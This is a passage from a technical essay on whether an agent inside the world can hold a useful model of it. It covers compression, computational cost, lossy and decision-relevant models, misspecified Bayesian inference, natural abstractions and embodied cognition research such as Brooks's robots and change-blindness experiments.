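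If there is only one branch and its laws involve chance, the description needs just as many bits, and there is no simple whole to describe instead. A gram of radium undergoes about 37 billion decays a second. Even at one bit per decay, a complete history of that gram would fill one of those disks in 27 seconds. A description of a single moment needs only the results that still affect the present state, so its length cannot exceed the capacity of the rest. Results that are more predictable than a coin toss also take less than one bit each.

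A deterministic theory could remove the need to store each apparently random result if a short program could generate them all, as one can generate the digits of π. No finite record of results can rule this out, but no established theory generates quantum results in this way. On present evidence, a part of the world might be able to store the laws and the universal wave function, if there is one, but probably not the exact state of the world its inhabitants see.

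### What it costs to unpack the program

Even if a program that generates the world is short enough for one part of the world to store, that part has no room to write out the full result, because the rest of the world has more bits than the part does. The part can compute one detail at a time and discard the others, but this still takes working memory and time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not measure.

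We can infer almost nothing about how long a program runs from its length. Calude and colleagues use Chaitin's result about $\Sigma(n)$, the largest whole number that a program of at most $n$ bits can print. This function eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate. The program that prints $\Sigma(n)$ is at most $n$ bits long, but its running time is on the order of $\Sigma(n)$, so no computable formula gives an upper limit on how long short programs take to finish.

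Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this cost in 1988. In one common version, the *logical depth* of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest:

$$D_s(x) = \min\{T(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \leq K(x) + s\}$$

Here $T(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes. The allowance $s$ keeps the measure from depending on a very slow program when one a few bits longer is much faster. A billion zeros are shallow because a simple loop prints them quickly. A billion coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program is little more than a list of the results. Bennett's example of a deeper object is a table of the positions of the Moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from having to calculate the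 later positions.

Stephen Wolfram's *computational irreducibility* concerns processes rather than finished strings. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its state after $t$ steps with much less work than carrying out the steps. Two simple cellular automata show the difference. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, starting with a single cell on. In Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. The resulting pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers marked, so the state of any cell after a million steps can be found by comparing two binary numbers of about 20 digits. In Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's current state if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both off, and the opposite state otherwise. No one knows a comparable shortcut for the middle cell, and running the rule for a million steps takes on the order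 of $10^{12}$ cell updates.

Both rules fit on one line, so they have equally low complexity. Wolfram conjectures that irreducible processes are common in nature, but nobody has proved that Rule 30 is one of them, and someone may still find a shortcut for it. The astronomer's eclipse prediction is evidence that some questions about our world have shortcuts.

### Trading time for memory

The program also needs room for intermediate results. For a long time, computer scientists thought that a computation of $t$ steps could in general need almost $t$ bits of memory. The best general method, from 1975, reduced this only to about $t/\log t$. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that far less is enough:

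$$\text{TIME}[t] \subseteq \text{SPACE}\big[\sqrt{t \log t}\,\big]$$

A multitape Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that keeps its data on several long tapes and can move along each tape by only one cell per step. If such a machine answers a yes-or-no question in $t$ steps, another machine can answer it with memory proportional to $\sqrt{t\log t}$. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps can be done with about 6.3 million bits of memory, or less than a megabyte. Williams at first assumed he had made a mistake, according to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025).

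The proof divides the computation into blocks of $b$ steps. In one block, the machine can reach only about $b$ cells on each tape, so the block's result depends only on the state at the end of the previous block and on the few earlier blocks in which the machine last used those cells. Those blocks depend on a few earlier ones. These dependencies form a tree with the final answer at the root and about $t/b$ levels. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores about $b$ bits at every level, or about $t$ bits in total, which saves no space.

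James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same $b$ bits at every level, even though they are already full of other results. A simpler version of the trick shows how this is possible. Suppose two registers contain numbers $a$ and $b'$ that some other calculation still needs, and the program wants to add the product of $x$ and $y$ to a third register. It can temporarily add $x$ to the first register and $y$ to the second, and use the identity

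$$xy = (a+x)(b'+y) - (a+x)b' - a(b'+y) + ab'$$

With $a = 5$, $b' = 7$, $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, this is $70 - 49 - 50 + 35 = 6$. The program adds the four terms to the third register one at a time, then subtracts $x$ and $y again, which restores the first two registers. It never needs an empty register for $x$ or $y$, but it has to recompute them several times.

With Cook and Mertz's method, each level of the tree needs only about $\log b$ bits of its own. The total is therefore about

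$$b + \frac{t}{b}\log b$$

and choosing $b = \sqrt{t\log t}$ makes both terms about equal to Williams's bound. One difficulty remains, because the program does not know in advance which blocks depend on which. It tries every possible pattern of movement between blocks, and rejects a pattern as soon as a block contradicts it.

This recomputation takes an enormous amount of time. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, give the running time as $2^{O(\sqrt{t\log t})}$, where the $O$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. If that factor were 1, simulating a trillion steps would take about $2^{6{,}300{,}000}$ steps, and Lloyd's limit of $10^{120}$ operations for the observable universe would be enough to simulate only about 12,000. Henzinger and colleagues shorten the time to $2^{O(\sqrt{t})}$, which is still exponential, by borrowing a very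 large memory full of other data and restoring its contents afterwards. Williams leaves open whether saving less memory would take less time.

The theorem also has conditions that matter for a model of the world. It does not cover random-access machines in general, which can jump to any memory location in one step, because one block may then depend on too many others. It does cover them if a simple rule fixes in advance which locations the machine will visit. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, lists randomised and quantum computation among the other cases the theorem leaves open. For machines whose tapes extend in $d$ dimensions, Williams proves a weaker bound, $(t\log t)^{1 - 1/(d+1)}$, which is $(t\log t)^{3/4}$ in three dimensions.

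In a world where influences spread only from neighbour to neighbour, these bounds save no memory over direct simulation. A program that finds the middle cell of Rule 30 after a million steps never has to store more than about a million cells at once, because cells further away cannot affect the answer in time. The program takes about $10^{12}$ steps, for which Williams's formula gives 6.3 million bits. In three dimensions, an answer $T$ steps ahead depends on about $T^3$ cells and takes about $T^4$ updates, and the formula again gives slightly more than $T^3$. The theorem saves memory in computations that use much more tape than the formula gives for their running time.

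A newer result might help with Rule 30. According to Henzinger and colleagues, a manuscript from the AI company OpenAI reports that $t$ moves of a single-tape machine can be simulated in about $t^{2/5}$ memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. A single-tape machine can run Rule 30 for $T$ steps in about $T^2$ moves, so if the manuscript is correct, about $T^{4/5}$ memory, which is less than the width of the row, would be enough for large $T$.

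Quantum theory allows a larger saving. In the 1990s, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed that a classical computer can find the probability of a given result of a quantum computation without storing the wave function. It adds up the contributions of all the paths from the starting state to that result, one path at a time. For 300 qubits and 1,000 operations that each split a path in two, the computer needs memory for only one path and a running total, perhaps a few thousand bits, instead of all the amplitudes, but it would have to add up as many as $10^{301}$ paths. A demon with the universe's initial wave function and enough time might therefore calculate the probabilities of later results without storing all the later amplitudes, although it could not finish such a sum inside the universe.

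### Having the program and knowing the world

A part of the world that stored the world's program would still not know most of the facts the program determines. Similarly, the rules of chess can be learned in an afternoon and determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs. They point out that standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow for it, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. They concede that a small agent could have an exact description of its world, but by that standard the agent would not know which world it is in.

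The Bayesian standard is too demanding, since it would also mean that nobody knows the rules of chess. But Laplace's intellect was supposed to be uncertain of nothing, and a reasoner that cannot work out whether it will rain tomorrow does not meet that description, whatever information it stores. It is more accurate to say that such a reasoner knows the laws and the initial state, but knows other facts only as far as it can compute them. It may still have reasonable opinions about the rest. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a test for such opinions, roughly that no quickly computable betting strategy should be able to make unlimited profits against them.

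The reasoner would also need a way to tell that its program was the right one. A very short program can run every possible program in turn, and if our world is computable, it will eventually produce a full description of our world. A reasoner who had this program would not learn anything about our world from it, because the reasoner could not tell which output was ours. To test a candidate program, a reasoner has to compare the program's consequences with its own observations, and MIRI's essay notes that one cannot tell how much credit a hypothesis deserves without knowing what it predicts.

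The reasoner does not need all the consequences for this. Physicists solved the equation of quantum mechanics for the hydrogen atom on paper, and the solution matched the light hydrogen gives off. They are confident that the same equation governs a protein, even though nobody can solve it exactly for one.

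## Models that leave detail out

A pilot about to land needs to know the wind over the runway, but not the position of every molecule in it. The most common answer to the capacity argument is that other reasoners, like the pilot, need to record only the distinctions that matter to them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes this view of artificial agents, whose models need to capture only the properties relevant to their purpose. This answer is consistent with the counting argument, because a record that leaves out detail fits many possible worlds. Whether it is a good answer depends on how much storage a useful record takes and how well a reasoner can think with one.

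### The storage cost of a record with errors

Shannon's theory gives an exact trade-off between storage and accuracy. Let $X$ be the thing to describe, $\hat X$ the record of it, and $d(X,\hat X)$ a measure of how wrong the record is. The *rate–distortion function* is the smallest number of bits that describes $X$ to within an average error $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x \mid x)\,:\;E[d(X,\hat X)] \leq D} I(X;\hat X)$$

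The minimum is over all ways of producing a record whose average error is at most $D$. For a long series of fair coin tosses, with $d$ as the fraction of wrong bits, the function is

$$R(D) = 1 - h(D), \qquad h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

for $D$ up to one half. At $D = 0.11$, $h(D)$ is almost exactly 0.5, so a reasoner that tolerates 11 per cent wrong bits needs only half the storage. Storing half the tosses and guessing the rest would also halve the storage, but 25 per cent of the bits would then be wrong.

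A row of seven switches shows how a good code does better than guessing. The row has 128 settings, and Richard Hamming found 16 of them that all differ from each other in at least three places. Each of the 16 has seven neighbours that differ from it in one place, and no two share a neighbour, so together they cover all 16 × 8 = 128 settings. A 4-bit record of which of the 16 is nearest therefore gets at most one switch wrong, and on average it gets 12.5 per cent of them wrong. Longer codes do better and can come as close as we like to $R(D)$.

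This helps a reasoner that is slightly too small, but hardly helps one that is far too small. If the part has a millionth of the capacity of the rest, and the rest is as irregular as coin tosses, the formula gives an error rate of 49.94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A small reasoner therefore has to choose what to get right instead of spreading its errors evenly over the world.

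### Errors measured in lost reward

To make that choice, we can count a wrong bit as an error only if it leads to a worse decision. If $r(x,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ when the world is in state $x$, the error is the reward lost by not taking the best action:

$$d(x,a) = \max_{a'} r(x,a') - r(x,a)$$

A model that records only what matters for a decision can need almost no storage. Suppose a world has a million switches, one of which controls a bridge, and a traveller cares only whether the bridge is open. The traveller can make perfect decisions with a one-bit record that leaves out the other 999,999 switches.

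A record with few wrong bits can also be useless. Suppose a lock opens with the left key if an even number of its million switches are up, and with the right key otherwise. A record that is wrong about a single switch leads to the wrong key, whereas one bit recording whether the number is even leads to the correct one. Working out that bit requires checking every switch, so a reasoner that stores less may still have to observe just as much.

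The traveller also has to know in advance what will matter. If the bridge closes permanently and is replaced by a ferry controlled by a different switch, the stored bit is useless.

### Choosing what to keep

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the *information bottleneck* in 1999 for cases where the reasoner wants to predict something but has no particular reward in mind. If $X$ is what it observes and $Y$ is what it wants to predict, it chooses a memory $M$ of $X$ that minimises

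$$I(X;M) - \beta\, I(M;Y)$$

The first term is the storage used, and the second is the useful information kept, valued at $\beta$ per bit. Suppose a switch will be in the same position tomorrow with probability 0.89. Storing its position today takes 1 bit and gives half a bit of information about its position tomorrow. If $\beta$ is below about 1.6, the best memory stores nothing. Above that, the best memory stores the position, roughly at first and more accurately as $\beta$ rises.

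Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield asked how much a reasoner can forget without predicting any worse. Their *causal states* group together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future:

$$\text{past}_1 \sim \text{past}_2 \iff P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2)$$

A lamp flashes red or green, and green flashes always come in pairs. A coin toss decides the colour of every flash except the second green in a pair. To predict the flashes as well as possible, an observer only has to remember whether the last one began a pair, so a record of a million flashes can be reduced to one of two causal states. The last flash began a pair a third of the time, so the entropy of the causal states is about 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that no other summary that predicts equally well has a lower entropy.

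A series of fair coin tosses has only one causal state, and predicting it takes no memory, because past tosses give no information about future ones. Its Kolmogorov complexity is nevertheless as high as possible, so lossless compression saves no storage. A reasoner that only needs to predict can therefore discard exactly the irregular details that make the world incompressible. Unlike the lamp, however, some simple processes have infinitely many causal states.

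Causal states still keep everything predictable, whether or not it matters. *Value-equivalent* models keep only what affects decisions. Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined them in 2020 for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies (ways of choosing actions) and $V$ a set of functions that estimate the future reward available from each state. Two models $m$ and $m'$ are value-equivalent if, for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every function $v$ in $V$,

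$$E_m[r + \gamma v(s') \mid s, \pi] = E_{m'}[r + \gamma v(s') \mid s, \pi]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a maze where the wallpaper changes in a regular cycle, a value-equivalent model can leave out the wallpaper, though the causal states have to include it. Google DeepMind's program MuZero learned chess and Go with a model of this general kind, trained to predict rewards, good moves and likely winners, but not to reconstruct the board.

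A model can leave out more detail when it is used for fewer purposes. Grimm and colleagues showed that adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule out models, and that if the sets include every policy and function, only the true environment remains.

### Energy wasted on useless memory

Memory that predicts nothing also costs energy. Susanne Still and colleagues proved this in 2012 for a physical system driven by a changing signal, such as a molecule in a varying electric field. The system's state carries $I_{\text{mem}}$ bits about the current value of the signal and $I_{\text{pred}}$ bits about its next value. When the signal changes, the average energy wasted is

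$$W = k\theta \ln 2\,(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}})$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\theta$ is the temperature. If the signal is a fresh coin toss at every step and the system stores it exactly, the system wastes about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per step at room temperature. If the signal keeps its value with probability 0.89, like the switch, the waste is half as much.

The result gives a physical reason for leaving detail out, but the reason is weak in practice because ordinary electronics waste far more energy for other reasons. The result also assumes that the system does not affect the signal, which is not true of a reasoner that acts on its surroundings.

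### When no hypothesis is true

A record can omit detail and still be true. For example, "five of the ten switches are up" can be true even though it omits which five. But if the number of switches that will be up next depends on *which* five are up now, any law based on the number alone will be wrong. The lamp's two causal states avoid this problem because the detail they omit never affects later flashes. Omitted detail usually does affect what happens later, and a reasoner with room only for simplified laws then has no true hypothesis, so realizability fails.

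Bayesian reasoning still offers one guarantee. As MIRI's essay explains, a reasoner that gives hypothesis $q$ an initial probability $\pi(q)$ gives any series of observations at least $\pi(q)$ times the probability that $q$ gives it. If we score predictions in bits, the reasoner's total score is never worse than that of $q$ by more than

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(q)}$$

With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, a Bayesian predictor's total log loss is at most 10 bits more than that of the best hypothesis, however long it predicts and even if none of the hypotheses is true. But this guarantee covers only predictions. MIRI lists what can go wrong without realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true: probabilities may not match frequencies, estimates of averages and hidden causes may be badly wrong, and beliefs may oscillate forever.

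Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where the beliefs settle when the observations are independent of each other. If the true distribution is $p$, the reasoner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses $q$ with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is the average number of extra bits that $q$ loses per observation because it is not $p$. The closest hypothesis can be a bad guide to action. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it does so 40 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. The divergences are 0.117 and 0.151 bits, so the reasoner settles on 40 per cent. After 100,000 tosses, its odds in favour of this are typically around $10^{1{,}000}$ to 1. It now bets on tails and loses most of its bets, although the hypothesis it rejected would have told it to bet on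 heads.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the reasoner may never settle on one. If the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 40 and 60 per cent heads, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the reasoner is nearly certain of one hypothesis, at odds of about $10^{17}$ to 1. But this difference follows a random walk that always returns to zero eventually, and the reasoner later becomes just as certain of the other hypothesis.

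An agent inside the world has a further difficulty because its actions affect what it observes. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended Berk's idea to such agents in 2016. In their equilibrium, an agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest available fit to the data those actions produce, so it may never see the data that would change its mind.

### Hypotheses about only part of the world

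Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, from 2020 onwards, for reasoners in this position. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation, even those the reasoner has no idea how to predict. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions. "Every even-numbered switch is up" becomes the set of all distributions in which that is certain, with no restriction on the odd-numbered switches. This hypothesis can be exactly true and take one line to store, even if the odd-numbered switches follow no pattern the reasoner could represent.

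To act on a set $C$, the agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{P \in C} E_P[r(a)]$$

If the true distribution is in $C$, the agent's average payoff is at least the amount it counted on. For the coin, $C$ might contain every chance of heads from 40 to 80 per cent. A bet that pays 1 on heads is then worth at least 0.4, and the same bet on tails is worth at least 0.2. An agent that had to bet would therefore choose heads, which is correct for the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

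This approach makes the agent cautious. It would take a certain 0.45 over the bet on heads, although the bet is really worth 0.6. A set wide enough to be safe may give a guarantee too weak to be useful. The approach also still assumes a weaker form of realizability, in which the world must satisfy at least one of the reasoner's hypotheses. A small reasoner can meet this requirement even though it usually cannot hold a true hypothesis about everything.

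### Agents that start from their own limits

Most theories of artificial agents place the agent outside its environment and give it as much memory as it needs. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, instead let the environment compute the agent. A designer chooses only the agent's initial program $\pi_1$, which may be at most $l$ bits long. The laws of the environment determine everything after that, including how fast the program runs, whether it grows and whether it survives. The most intelligent agent is the program with the highest expected value $V$:

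$$\pi_1^* = \arg\max_{|\pi_1| \leq l} V(\pi_1)$$

In their example, the agent is a square of cells in Conway's Game of Life, and its value is how long one pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good program may have to detect and avoid them. The definition compares programs by their results, so it needs no special treatment of self-reference, and the best program models itself only as far as is useful.

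This shows that "the best agent of a given size" makes sense even if no agent of that size could describe its world. But it doesn't explain how such an agent would reason. MIRI objects that Orseau and Ring define intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world, a viewpoint no embedded agent can have. Evaluating $V$ also requires knowing or estimating the environment's laws, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know little about the laws of our own universe.

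The *big world hypothesis*, named by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton in 2024, is the idea that the world is much bigger than any agent in it. An agent that cannot store the best solution for the whole world may do better to keep a rough solution for its present surroundings and revise it as they change. For example, a traveller with one sheet of paper can draw a good map of the current town and erase it on reaching the next. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues say this requires absorbing, keeping and discarding the right information. They argue that existing test environments do not faithfully reproduce the difference in size between agent and world, and they propose criteria for better ones.

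Researchers usually reproduce it by capping the agent's memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit from embedding instead. Their environment can carry out any computation, and each location in it changes according to its near neighbours, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite region of this environment, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. They propose that an agent should seek *interactivity*:

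$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and "past" and "future" are the agent's inputs and outputs. Interactivity is low for an agent that always does the same thing, because its future is simple. It is also low for an agent that acts at random, because its past does not help predict its future. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

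Because nobody can compute $K$ in general, they replaced it with prediction errors. The score then measures how much better an agent that keeps learning predicts its own behaviour than a copy that has stopped learning. They proved that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could, but this follows almost automatically from the definition of the score, which gives such an agent zero. The theorem therefore does not show that a small agent must keep learning to pursue some other goal. In an experiment where agents observed only their own actions, deep networks of a common nonlinear type failed to sustain a high score, while deep linear networks succeeded and did better with more layers.

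### How much of a model a capable agent contains

These proposals allow an agent to get by with very little of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a limit in the other direction. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and always faces the same transition probabilities. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then work out the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

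$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in the next 100 presses, or more than 30 times, and its first action indicates which it chose. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. The investigator repeats the offer with 31, 32 and so on, and can infer the probability from the number at which the agent's choice changes.

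With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}001$, the error is at most about 0.02 for a transition with a probability of 0.3. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit is 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. Even a general agent could therefore leave out such a rare transition by treating it as impossible. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate results needs no model at all. They tested the method on agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

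The theorem is consistent with Grimm and colleagues' finding that a value-equivalent model can leave out less detail the more purposes it has to serve. It can also limit how general an agent can be in a large world. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. A row of ten switches has more than a million for each action, and each added switch quadruples that number. If those probabilities follow no simple rule, an agent much smaller than the row cannot contain them all, so it cannot be good at every goal that can be stated in terms of the exact settings.

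How much detail an agent must model therefore depends largely on what its goals are about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof concern the hidden states, and the agent can achieve one without noticing. Its first action depends only on which outcome is likelier, and after that it can do no better than move at random. Cifuentes points out that if goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A time limit might also make the theorem false. An agent whose goals are about tables and chairs doesn't need to model atoms, as long as a model of tables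 and chairs predicts well enough.

### Whether the world has good summaries

Information theory doesn't guarantee that a short description of the world will be useful. If the future of every table depended on the exact position of every atom in it, a short description would be of little use. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that short descriptions do work in our world. Wentworth writes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that we can divide the world into chunks so that a short summary of each chunk contains the information that is relevant far away from it. He adds that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

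One argument for leaving out detail is that influences spread from neighbour to neighbour, and information that passes through many noisy steps almost disappears unless something preserves it nearly perfectly. In a row of switches where each copies the one before but makes a mistake 11 per cent of the time, the second switch carries half a bit about the first, and after ten copies only 0.005 bits remain. So only a few well-preserved quantities matter at a distance. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, whose effects on it the mouse couldn't predict. Chaos also destroys the influence of most details and leaves conserved quantities such as energy.

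*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a good summary of several parts of a system by two conditions. Once we know the summary, we can learn nothing more about one part from the others, and we can work out the summary from any one part. The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions for well-separated regions of the gas. Every region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in another.

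Wentworth and Lorell proved that such a summary is, in principle, easy to share. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a concept that accounts for the connection between those parts. If Alice's concept meets both conditions, Bob's concept contains enough information to determine Alice's. No weaker conditions guarantee this. The theorem also allows for small errors. It does not show that suitable summaries exist, and Wentworth and Lorell say that many systems have none.

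Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, raise several objections to the wider programme. One is that a summary depends on how we divide the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a room, the position of each reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions share information. But if we describe the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, those two quantities may share no information. They also doubt that results about infinite distances apply to everyday concepts. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out its influence long before it reaches another galaxy.

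Their most important objection here is that no theorem shows the summaries to be short. Wentworth once described the claim that they are short as basically proven, but has since accepted that he overstated it. Shared information can also be useless in practice, because even when one quantity determines another, working out the second from the first may take a calculation that nobody can finish. It is also unclear whether different minds learn the same features. Erik and colleagues cite studies in which separate neural networks learned similar features, but also one in which networks with the same design and training data learned different ones.

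Wentworth's strongest evidence is that science works, which would be impossible if every prediction required every detail. This is convincing for gases, orbits and other subjects in which science has succeeded, but it is weaker evidence about the world in general, because scientists make the most progress where a short summary is enough to make predictions.

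## Using the world itself instead of a stored copy

A reasoner that has left a detail out of its model can often find it by looking. Someone who has forgotten what is in a cupboard can open the door, and needs to remember only where the cupboard is. Some roboticists and psychologists think that people and animals work like this most of the time. If so, a reasoner rarely needs the full description that the capacity argument rules out.

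### Robots without a map

Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks summed up this view by saying that the world is its own best model, because it is complete and always up to date. Most robots of the time built a detailed internal model of a room and planned their movements in it, so a plan could fail if the room changed in the meantime. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued that computer design had shaped how researchers pictured thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

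Brooks built his robots in layers, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

1. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything nearby.
2. The middle layer chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The top layer looked for a distant open place and steered towards it, overriding the random direction.

The robot Allen's control layers all ran at once, so it could head for a distant place and still avoid a person who stepped in front of it. It did this without keeping a record of where people were.

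Another of the laboratory's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One set of circuits drove the robot up to a can and stopped it there, without sending any message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert didn't need to store which stage of the task it had reached, because its sensors could detect this from the position of its body.

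Brooks rejected only the traditional kind of representation, in which every object has its own entry in an objective model. When critics accused him of banning all representation, he replied that a robot can have "representations which are partial models of the world". Jordanous (2020) quotes this reply in *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with one of Brooks's papers.

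### The world as an outside memory

In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception* (1992), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan applies a similar idea to human vision, treating the outside world as an external memory that people consult by moving their eyes. On this view, a scene seems full of detail because any detail is available as soon as we look for it. Similarly, someone who holds a bottle with closed eyes feels a whole bottle, though their fingers touch only a few parts of it.

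In 2001 O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë developed this into a theory that seeing is a way of exploring the environment and depends on knowing how the appearance of things changes as we move. This knowledge takes storage too, but it is general enough to apply to bottles we have never seen. Virsu and Vanni (2002), in *Perceptions as hypotheses of the outside world*, object that perceiving something means activating a stored model of it, which gives memory a much larger role.

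The best-known evidence for an outside memory is *change blindness*, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark showed people two alternating versions of a photograph, separated by an 80-millisecond blank screen. People took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to something central to the scene, and 10.9 seconds to find a change to something marginal. Without the blanks, they took about 0.9 seconds. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. Two people then carried a door between them, and another person took the stranger's place behind it. Eight of the 15 pedestrians didn't notice.

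Some researchers concluded that our impression of seeing a detailed world is a "grand illusion". Noë, Pessoa and Thompson reply in *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (2000) that these researchers misunderstand what seeing is like, and that change blindness is no longer puzzling once we think of seeing as exploration over time. O'Regan called the impression of richness a kind of illusion in 1992, but in *No evidence for neural filling-in* (1998) he wrote that vision is perhaps not an illusion, though it is at any rate not "pictorial".

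Change blindness is weaker evidence than it seems that people store little of what they see. To notice a change, a person has to store the old version and compare it with the new one, so someone who stored the old version but didn't make the comparison would also miss the change. Recognition tests show that people can store a great deal. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. Afterwards, when people saw one of these pictures beside a new picture of a different kind of object, they chose the one they had seen before 92 per cent of the time. They were still right 87 per cent of the time when the new picture showed the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet with its door open instead of closed.

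### Copying a pattern of blocks

Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, studied how people choose between looking and remembering when they can do either. People used a mouse to copy a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a screen as quickly as possible. The pattern stayed in view, and an eye-tracker recorded when they looked at it. Each block took longer to copy if they remembered less:

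| Steps for one block | What the person already remembered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look, pick up, look, put down | Neither colour nor position | 3.0 s |
| Pick up, look, put down | Colour | 2.5 s |
| Look, pick up, put down | Position | 2.0 s |
| Pick up, put down | Both | 1.5 s |

All seven participants used the slowest method most often. Some looked at the pattern as many as 18 times, although four looks would have been enough for someone who memorised two blocks at a time. When Ballard and colleagues moved the pattern 70 degrees away from the copy, so that looking took more effort, the average fell from 1.3 looks per block to 1.0. When all the blocks were the same colour, and so easier to remember, the average fell to 0.7.

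In another experiment, the computer changed the colour of a block in the pattern while the person's eyes were moving towards it. When the person was about to pick up a matching block, they looked at the pattern only 50 milliseconds longer than usual, which suggests that they had remembered little about the block's colour from earlier looks. When they had already picked up a block of the old colour, they looked for 129 milliseconds longer than usual, so they seem to have remembered the colour while they needed it. This experiment had only three participants.

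Pelz, in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (1995), repeated the basic experiment with real blocks in four colours. People looked at the pattern 2.0 times for the first block but 1.2 times for the last, so they remembered some of it as they went along. In a related experiment without the pattern in view, people could copy up to four blocks from memory with few errors. The colours of all eight blocks amount to 16 bits, a tiny amount for a human brain, so a lack of capacity does not explain why people looked back. Keeping information ready for use seems to take more effort than looking again.

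Bogacz (1997), in *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?*, suggests that people looked so often because the task was unfamiliar. Julie Epelboim objects more broadly, in *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world* (1997), that such experiments neglect the importance of meaning, purpose and learning. Some of the original researchers also later found more memory than the early accounts suggested. Hayhoe, Karn and colleagues (2001) reported that people copying blocks use precise memories of where things are to aim their eyes, and build up the layout of a scene over many looks. Knowing where to look therefore requires some stored information about the world.

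### Turning the piece instead of imagining it

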